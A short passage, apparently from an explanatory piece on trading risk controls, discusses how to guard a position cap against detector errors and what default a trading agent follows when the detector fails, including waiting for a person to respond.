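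The second data source suggested earlier would catch most such errors, and a limit on how much the cap can fall in a day would give someone time to correct the rest. The owner also has to decide what happens if the detector stops working. Keeping the last cap is dangerous if the market changes during the outage, while selling everything is certain to incur trading costs. For shares bought without borrowing, the safer default is usually to block new purchases and keep existing positions until a person responds, but an agent that hedges options would still need permission to adjust its hedge.
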